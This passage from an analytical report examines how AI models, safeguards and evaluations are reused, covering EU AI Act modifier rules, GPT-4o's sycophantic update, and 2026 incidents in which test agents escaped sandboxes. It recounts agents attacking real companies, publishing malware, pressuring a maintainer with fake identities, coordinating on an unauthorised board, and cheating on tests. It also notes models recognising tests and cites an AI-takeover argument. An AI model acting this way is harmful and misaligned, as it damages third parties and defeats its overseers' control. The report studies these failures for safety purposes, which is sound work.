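| Application builder | Users, instructions and connected tools | Whether the product works | May be the provider of an AI system |
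| Outside evaluator | What the developer shares | The versions the developer supplies | Adviser, not provider |

No party has all the information. The developer could search the training data for planted documents but does not know about the appointment tool. The application builder knows about the tool but may know little about the model beyond its name and a web page.

Outside evaluators usually examine only the developer's own versions of a model, so they would not find a fault that a fine-tuner added later. This is the case under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. Evaluators get access to a version with as few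 safeguards as possible, and under the chapter 20 working days is long enough for most tests.

### What descendants keep of the record

Fine-tuners learn about a published model mainly from its model card, which describes the model's uses, performance and risks. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) links adapted models to their parents, using the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. One IBM model had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own, so a fault introduced in either of those two could have spread much further than a fault in the other 16.

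About two-thirds of models had a model card. Models with a parent or child almost always had one, though some cards were only a few characters long. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derivative models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning software. A card is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the model.

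A shorter model card is not always worse, because a fine-tuner can link to the parent model's test results and describe only the change. But those results come from testing the parent, not the fine-tuned model, and in 23 per cent of parent-child pairs even the listed task was different.

Licences changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When descendants of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. This may breach the original terms, and it means a developer two generations later may never learn that the original maker had limited the model's use.

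Laufer and colleagues build on smaller studies. Horwitz and colleagues assembled a dataset of 1.1 million models. Duan and colleagues searched about 15,000 models for violations of copyleft licences, which require derived models to keep the same terms.

These records contain what people declared about their models, not how the models behave or whether anyone tested them. A hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a model with millions of users, and models that companies fine-tune privately are missing. The study shows that documentation becomes sparser from one generation of public models to the next, but it doesn't measure how much harm this causes.

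### When a modifier becomes responsible

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document each model, inform firms that build on it, and summarise its training data. If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from documenting the model and informing firms that build on it, so a fine-tuner who starts from such a model may have little more than the model card.

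The Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They are not binding, as Observador's *Bruxelas publica diretrizes sobre obrigações para fornecedores de modelos de IA* (2025) points out, but they are the Commission's official interpretation of the Act.

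According to the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured in operations. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. An earlier draft set a threshold of about 3 × 10²¹, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, so the final threshold for models without systemic risk whose original compute is unknown is about ten times as high.

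Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the amount of training data, D. Fine-tuning usually leaves N the same, so

C_new / C_old ≈ (N × D_new) / (N × D_old) = D_new / D_old

A firm that modified a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore become its provider only after training it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. If the firm in the medical example used a billion tokens, it would reach one five-thousandth of that limit.

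The European Commission argues that a relative threshold treats large and small models equally, since the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to balance regulation with innovation. A modifier who crosses it has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk.

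A much lower limit would create a great deal of paperwork. If each of the 320,000 descendants in the licence analysis required eight hours of documentation, the total would be about 2.6 million hours, much of it on models with few users.

But compute measures how much work went into a change, not how much the change matters. Souly and colleagues, for example, planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it originally. A submission to the Commission's consultation, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, called direct tests of capability the best measure, though it accepted that compute could provide legal certainty in the near term.

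Small changes can also add up. Suppose four firms modify a model in turn, each using 10 per cent of the original compute. Together they have used 40 per cent, but if each modification counts separately, none of them becomes a provider.

When a modification falls below the limit, the law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider stays responsible. It notes an exception for a modifier that markets the model under its own name or trademark. The original provider may never hear of the change, so the party with the legal responsibility may be unable to re-examine the model.

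The limit does not apply to the original developer's own changes. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the model still counts as the same model however much further training the developer does. The developer's duties continue throughout the model's life, but no amount of compute automatically requires the developer to start again.

Application builders have separate duties if their product counts as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that these duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product, and will cover systems already in service only if their design later changes significantly. As with the 737, this exemption gives a firm a reason to keep an old design or describe a change as minor.

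The compute thresholds may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists reviewing them among the Commission's priorities for the year.

### Models judged similarly safe

The Code of Practice also lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it gets lighter treatment for that risk.

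The reference model must meet three conditions. It must have undergone a full risk assessment, with a report to the Commission's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out. The developer must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about a model it made. Finally, there must be no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

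The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must not introduce any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must also score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that it could expect to raise the risk materially, and must leave a margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

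If a model passes for a given risk, the developer does not need an independent outside evaluation of that risk before release, and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from six-monthly reports on it. The developer still has to explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* defends the clause with the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company has shown that the largest is safe and puts similar safeguards on the others, three full assessments would largely repeat one another. Skilled evaluators are scarce and would probably find more by examining a new kind of model. The procedure also resembles a good inheritance review because it requires a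 comparison with a named earlier item, not just a claim of heritage.

The comparison is weakest for faults that do not affect test scores. For example, a quick capability test would not have revealed the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. The third condition covers only differences that the developer knows about, and a model that passes no longer has to be examined by an outsider, who might find others.

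A reference model from before the Code may also never have had a full assessment. It can qualify based on the developer's knowledge of it and the absence of known problems, much as a part can be accepted on its flight record. This exception will matter less as older models leave the market. Newer reference models must have completed the full process, which should prevent long chains of comparison like those in medical device clearance.

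### What triggers another test

The Code requires a developer to assess a model fully before release and to state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. The developer must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined that argument. The table shows how this applies to different changes.

| Change | What the developer must do | What may escape |
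|---|---|---|
| Greater capability or changed behaviour | Reassess if material | Changes it considers minor |
| Further training | Reassess if this materially changes the model | Training by downstream firms that it never hears about |
| Elapsed time | Send a new report every six months | Less capable models, and those whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed |
| New tools, uses or computing power | Reassess if material | Uses it does not know about |
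| Serious incident or near miss | Reassess if it undermines the safety argument | Events that nobody reports |

If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires reassessment, it has to finish the reassessment before releasing the change. Incidents involving a similar model also count as grounds for reassessment, which could help with the problem the spacecraft teams had when they copied one another's flight software.

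The Code leaves each company to decide when to run lighter tests between full assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the Code in 2025, but their safety frameworks have used different triggers for testing. In 2024, the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks called for new tests after a set period of fine-tuning or a set increase in effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as computing power. OpenAI's 2025 framework relied more on judgement and covered new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in deployment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model. Companies revise these documents often, so the details go out of date quickly.

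A rule that requires re-examination after a fixed amount of compute or time is easy to check, but a new tool can make an unchanged model more dangerous before that threshold is reached. A rule that requires re-examination after significant changes can cover the new tool, but only if somebody recognises that the tool matters.

Some changes would probably not trigger a re-examination under either approach. When Anthropic's engineers removed the compiler workaround in August 2025, they were maintaining code around the model and had no reason to think the model's behaviour would get worse. The medical fine-tuner might remove some of the base model's caution without reaching any compute limit or telling the developer. People may also gradually start using a model for something else without anyone ever deciding to change its conditions of use.

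### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

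OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. The update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially concluded that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

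An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points less than an honest one on the main signal, and each of three changes adds 0.8 to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still leads by 1.2 points after any one change and by 0.4 after any two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.4 and training starts to encourage it.

Testing the changes separately was only part of the problem, because OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch. None of its launch tests measured flattery specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. The model generally did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

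That trial was a poor check for flattery. People often enjoy agreeable answers, so their approval could have been a result of the flattery. The update's training also used approval as a reward, and the trial then used approval as evidence that the training had worked. The trial had the same weakness as a grader model that shares the mistakes of the model it grades.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable measurements. It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

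The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked then. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose 10 per cent of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70 per cent of the faulty ones and 20 per cent of the others. When they are uneasy, the chance of a fault is

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28

or 28 per cent. That would be too low to justify abandoning the update but high enough to justify a few more days of testing. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the answers that bothered them and checked whether the new model gave such answers more often than the old one.

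The way people used the model had also changed. OpenAI writes that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous in an answer about someone's health or marriage than in one about a spreadsheet. No update to the model had caused this change, so a rule triggered by updates would not have led anyone to look for it.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials looked good. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". OpenAI published this account itself a week after the launch, and its explanation of how the changes combined is tentative.

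### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the testers could raise a concern, but others decided whether to launch. The Code of Practice tries to make such decisions more independent by separating four responsibilities within a company: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring that it is adequate. A large company can meet this requirement partly by giving the monitoring job to a senior manager who does not also run research or products, and so has less to lose from a delay.

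The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on these duties because they are apparently the part of the Code that most needs clarification, and it provides a detailed checklist. However, the four responsibilities apply within the company that provides the model, so they do not settle what a fine-tuner or an application builder should check.

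The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It is too early to tell whether this oversight will lead companies to find more faults.

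For most reused models, the firms involved will have to divide the work by contract. In the medical example, the fine-tuner could repeat the developer's safety tests on the modified model and pass on the results with the original limits on use. The application builder could test the complete assistant, because only it has access to both the patients' messages and the appointment tool. It would need to repeat that test whenever the developer or fine-tuner changed the model, so both would have to agree to tell it about even changes they considered small.

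## Testing the pattern's predictions against AI incidents

In 2026, several AI developers sent models to an outside firm for safety tests, and the models broke into the computers of real organisations. The developers learned that dividing checks between companies does not guarantee that anyone checks the whole setup. These cases help test whether the pattern found in aerospace and older software also holds for AI, because the pattern was not based on them.

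### Three predictions and a rival explanation

If the pattern holds, unchanged components under new conditions and boundaries between organisations should each cause a larger share of serious faults than their number would suggest. The third prediction concerns safeguards, such as filters, isolated test environments and rules about what a model may access. A developer that keeps a safeguard because it worked on a weaker model is reusing an inherited component under new conditions, since the unchanged safeguard now has to work on a more capable model.

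The predictions would fail if most serious faults began in newly built components, inside a single organisation, or despite safeguards that staff had recently tested against the current model. A rival explanation is that the incidents happened because new models were more capable and behaved badly, and that inherited components had little effect. If so, a new model should cause harm where an older one in the same setting does not. The third prediction implies this too, so distinguishing the two explanations also requires asking whether a competent check of the safeguard would have prevented the harm.

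### A test environment with an open connection

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used Irregular, a security company, to measure how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. In one test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Developers reduce a model's usual safeguards for such tests to learn what it could do without them.

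Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's prompt told its Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which Irregular had built, was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes the contradiction to a misunderstanding between the two companies. As with the thruster file on Mars Climate Orbiter, finding the mismatch required comparing the two sides' work.

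Anthropic first found three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public collection, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application and then stopped. A fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave the exercise. It had no way to leave, and went on to attack an outside machine.

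The other three companies describe the same kind of error.

| Developer | What the developer reported | How it learned of the problem | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the first in January 2026 | Its own review of test records | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | A model attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
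| Meta | Its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another organisation | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 18 September, after press reports |

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI (2026) also refers to a misconfigured environment. In their initial accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not identify anyone whose job was to confirm that the environment was sealed. Anthropic writes that it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests and watch the logs during them, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

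Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons why nobody noticed. The company typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Its logs were full of attacks because attacking was the task. Fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which began in a single test scenario. On this basis, Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that we can learn more from the cases about managing a supplier than about four companies losing control of their models. But Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in three different scenarios, and the clash of names explains only one of them, whereas all three involved the open connection.

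Irregular says the clash of names happened because its first search missed a little-known site, which is an ordinary oversight and not a change in conditions. But a test like this can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. When Irregular designs a scenario, it checks that the fictional companies don't exist, but someone can register a name as a website afterwards. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before every run.

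These cases support the prediction about organisational boundaries, and they are stronger evidence because Anthropic missed this boundary while greatly increasing its scrutiny. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security campaign that began in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits that the campaign missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

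### A permission carried over from weaker models

The clearest case of an inherited safeguard comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the test's limits in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

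Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so that they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the connection, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

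AISI's permission for internet access resembles the unprotected conversion on Ariane 5. In both cases, people had considered a risk and accepted it for reasons that depended on the old conditions. AISI both made the judgement and ran the test, so no boundary between companies was involved. A rule requiring AISI to justify internet access again for each new model would have made it reconsider the permission. AISI has not announced such a rule, but it now plans to grant internet access only with an active justification, not by default.

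Some faults in the test were new. AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, which probably encouraged it to look for a solution outside them. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### How much the models contributed

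AISI's figures are also some of the best evidence for the rival explanation, because different models faced the same challenge with the same permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
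| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The nine runs are not independent, because later agents found and used instructions and accounts that one agent had left online. Even so, the open connection cannot explain why one model misused it much more often than the others.

Anthropic has moved towards the same view of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. It pointed out that Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from that reasoning. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

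The new diagnosis rests partly on experiments. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. The model still attacked when they made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

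The model's behaviour therefore made a large difference. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both can be true because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. A team that can fix only one of these before the next test would do better to start with the connection, which it can check directly.

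OpenAI's Hugging Face incident fits the rival explanation better. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls separating them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a highly capable internal research model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board.

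The isolation depended on another company's product, a service that supplied software packages to the test machines. Fortune (2026) reports that the models exploited a flaw in this service; no contractor had left a connection open. An inheritance review would have found no record of the flaw, because nobody knew about it, but reviewers could still have asked what would contain the models if the service failed. They might also have had a reason to ask, because OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's corrective plan covers alignment as well as containment, monitoring and incident response, which suggests that the company blames both the barriers and the models.

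Two other cases can be explained without a faulty barrier. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in June because the model so often exploited errors in the tests or used forbidden strategies. METR (2026) detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of testing software. The new model's behaviour is the obvious cause, but it also made an established test less informative, as the third prediction would lead one to expect of old tests.

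### Errors in training

Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained the model on its written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because they read the reasoning for signs of trouble, and rewarding or penalising it may teach a model to hide those signs. Engineers traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the training tasks, and found other problems there caused by accumulated code. This looks like an inherited fault, although Anthropic does not say how old the misconfigured parts were.

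The same investigation produced evidence against the first prediction. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating new training tasks faster than it could check them. Some could be solved only by cheating, and others rewarded it. In April the company stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for various faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors. The neglected parts were new, and they were neglected because there was too little review, not because anyone wrongly trusted an old design.

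These faults may have contributed to the models' behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was then willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it had misbehaved less before this training. The experiment shows that such tasks can lead to this behaviour, but it concentrated them far more than ordinary training would, so it doesn't show how much they contributed in July. If the faults did contribute, "the model behaved badly" is an incomplete explanation, because some of the bad behaviour began as a fault in a component.

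### Sorting the incidents

The table classifies nine incidents and training faults by where the main fault was. The 2025 cases include the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's infrastructure bugs.

| Case | Main fault | Class |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | New training changes in combination | New part |
| Claude's degraded answers, 2025 | Two recent errors, and an old compiler fault that a correction exposed | New and unchanged parts |
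| Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating, 2025 | Behaviour learned in training, which Anthropic detected late | New part |
| Anthropic's faulty training tasks, 2026 | Tasks created faster than staff could check them | New part |
| Accidental training on reasoning, 2026 | Misconfigurations in accumulated software | Unclear |
| Tests at Irregular, 2026 | Conflicting assumptions about internet access | Interface |
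| AISI's test, 2026 | A permission that suited weaker models | Changed conditions |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | A new model's behaviour, and an unknown flaw in purchased software | New and unchanged parts |
| Attack on a software maintainer | An agent's behaviour | New part |

New parts were at fault in six of the nine cases, and unchanged parts or changed conditions in three. This does not support the first prediction, but it does not refute it either, because "disproportionately" means relative to the number of components in use, and nobody has counted how many unchanged components these systems contained.

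The result for interfaces depends on how one counts the cases. The tests at Irregular count as one case in the table because one supplier made what seems to be the same error each time. Counting each developer separately would give four interface cases, as many as involve only a new part. Because the four companies made separate announcements, readers could easily take them for independent confirmations.

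The classification is also debatable. AISI's case could go under new parts, since Mythos 5 was new, and Hugging Face could go under changed conditions, since a stronger model was testing an old barrier. Almost any AI incident involves a new model and something older around it, so most of the table could be counted as evidence for either explanation. The prediction about safeguards has the strongest support, because AISI itself traced its failure to a judgement about earlier models, but one well-documented case cannot show that such failures are common.

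### What companies do not report

Nearly all of these cases come from companies describing their own failures. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google thought it did not have to disclose its incidents because Gemini had stopped before doing more. Google confirmed them only after newspapers reported them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that OpenAI did not disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, until Reuters made it public.

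A company can also miss its own incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it overlooked a set of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so without Anthropic's logs these cases might never have been discovered. Cybersecurity tests probably appear so often in the table partly because developers went back and searched past tests for incidents.

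Organisations that looked for incidents and found none are less visible. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents attacking third parties. Testing capable models therefore does not always lead to such incidents, although METR's main suite consists of software tasks that give an agent less reason to attack anything.

Independent investigations may improve the evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where noted. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks. In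 comments reported by The Decoder, METR acknowledged that tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs could take weeks or months.

### The first attempt that matters

All these failures were recoverable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a later one may not be. Developers can study and correct an AI system only while it is too weak to defeat them. If they build one that could, safety methods tested only on weaker systems will have to work the first time, because nobody will be able to try again after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve to repair a mistake.

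This is the Genesis problem on a much larger scale. Even if safety methods had a perfect record on weak systems, they might not work on a system that has options the weak ones lacked, just as a bracket that has carried 50 kilonewtons on many flights might not carry 60.

The main reply is that conditions will change gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test their safeguards at every step and repair any that fail. AISI likewise defends its tests as a way to find dangerous behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. The summer's incidents partly support this reply. The failures did limited damage, Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to alert other developers within days, and newer Claude models behaved better in the simulated copy.

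A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose ten steps separate today's models from one whose failure would be irreversible, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of making a safeguard useless. Developers test the safeguard after each of the first nine steps, have one chance to find each fault, and repair what they find. If the tests reveal a fault with probability d, the chance that the safeguard fails when it finally matters is

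1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1(1 − d))⁹

| Share of faults that the tests reveal | Chance of failure at the last step |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 90% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

Good tests remove most of the risk, but they cannot reduce it below 10 per cent, because no test on a weaker model reveals what the last step will change. Dividing the same total change into 100 smaller steps would lower that minimum to about 1 per cent, so gradual deployment will reassure someone who expects progress to be smooth in the ways that matter for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares think the last step could bring a large change, in which case the earlier tests would help much less.

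The incidents give mixed evidence about d. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, during which the company developed several more models. Repeated testing helps only if developers learn the result before they take the next steps.

### Retesting a model

After its incidents, Anthropic could make an exact copy of Mythos 5, return it to any point in the record, change one piece of evidence and run it many times. This gave it an advantage over engineers investigating a hardware failure such as that of the Genesis capsule, which NASA could not drop through the atmosphere again with the switches the other way up.

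Anthropic had noted in July that its internal research model stopped once it identified a target as real. In these reruns from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the stop may have been luck. Google's statement that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases needs the same caution. If the cases were independent, three stops in a row would be compatible with a model that continues up to 63 per cent of the time.

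An inherited AI safeguard is also easier to check than an inherited valve, because retesting it takes little effort. A developer can test the old barrier against each new model before relying on it, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do this under close supervision, ideally inside a second barrier. But copying a model exactly also copies its weaknesses, whereas two valves from the same factory differ at least slightly.

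The conditions of use are much harder to specify for an AI model than for a rocket. Engineers could have calculated Ariane 5's horizontal velocity in advance, but nobody can list every website, document and instruction that an agent with internet access will encounter. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects other gaps remain.

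Unlike a valve, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Meta's Muse Spark frequently identified test environments, according to iClarified's *Meta Introduces 'Muse Spark' Next-Gen AI With Contemplating Mode* (2026). Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure is hard to interpret, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a test. Its good behaviour in an obvious simulation would therefore be weak evidence about real use. So would its bad behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own simulated copy.

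This affects how much a developer can rely on experience with a model's predecessors. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 begins its argument for the model's safety with such experience. In its review, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model might have recognised them as tests. Anthropic did not yet know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real organisation in January. The attack was not the kind of sabotage the report assessed, so it does not refute the report's conclusion, but it was missing from the record people were using to judge the model.
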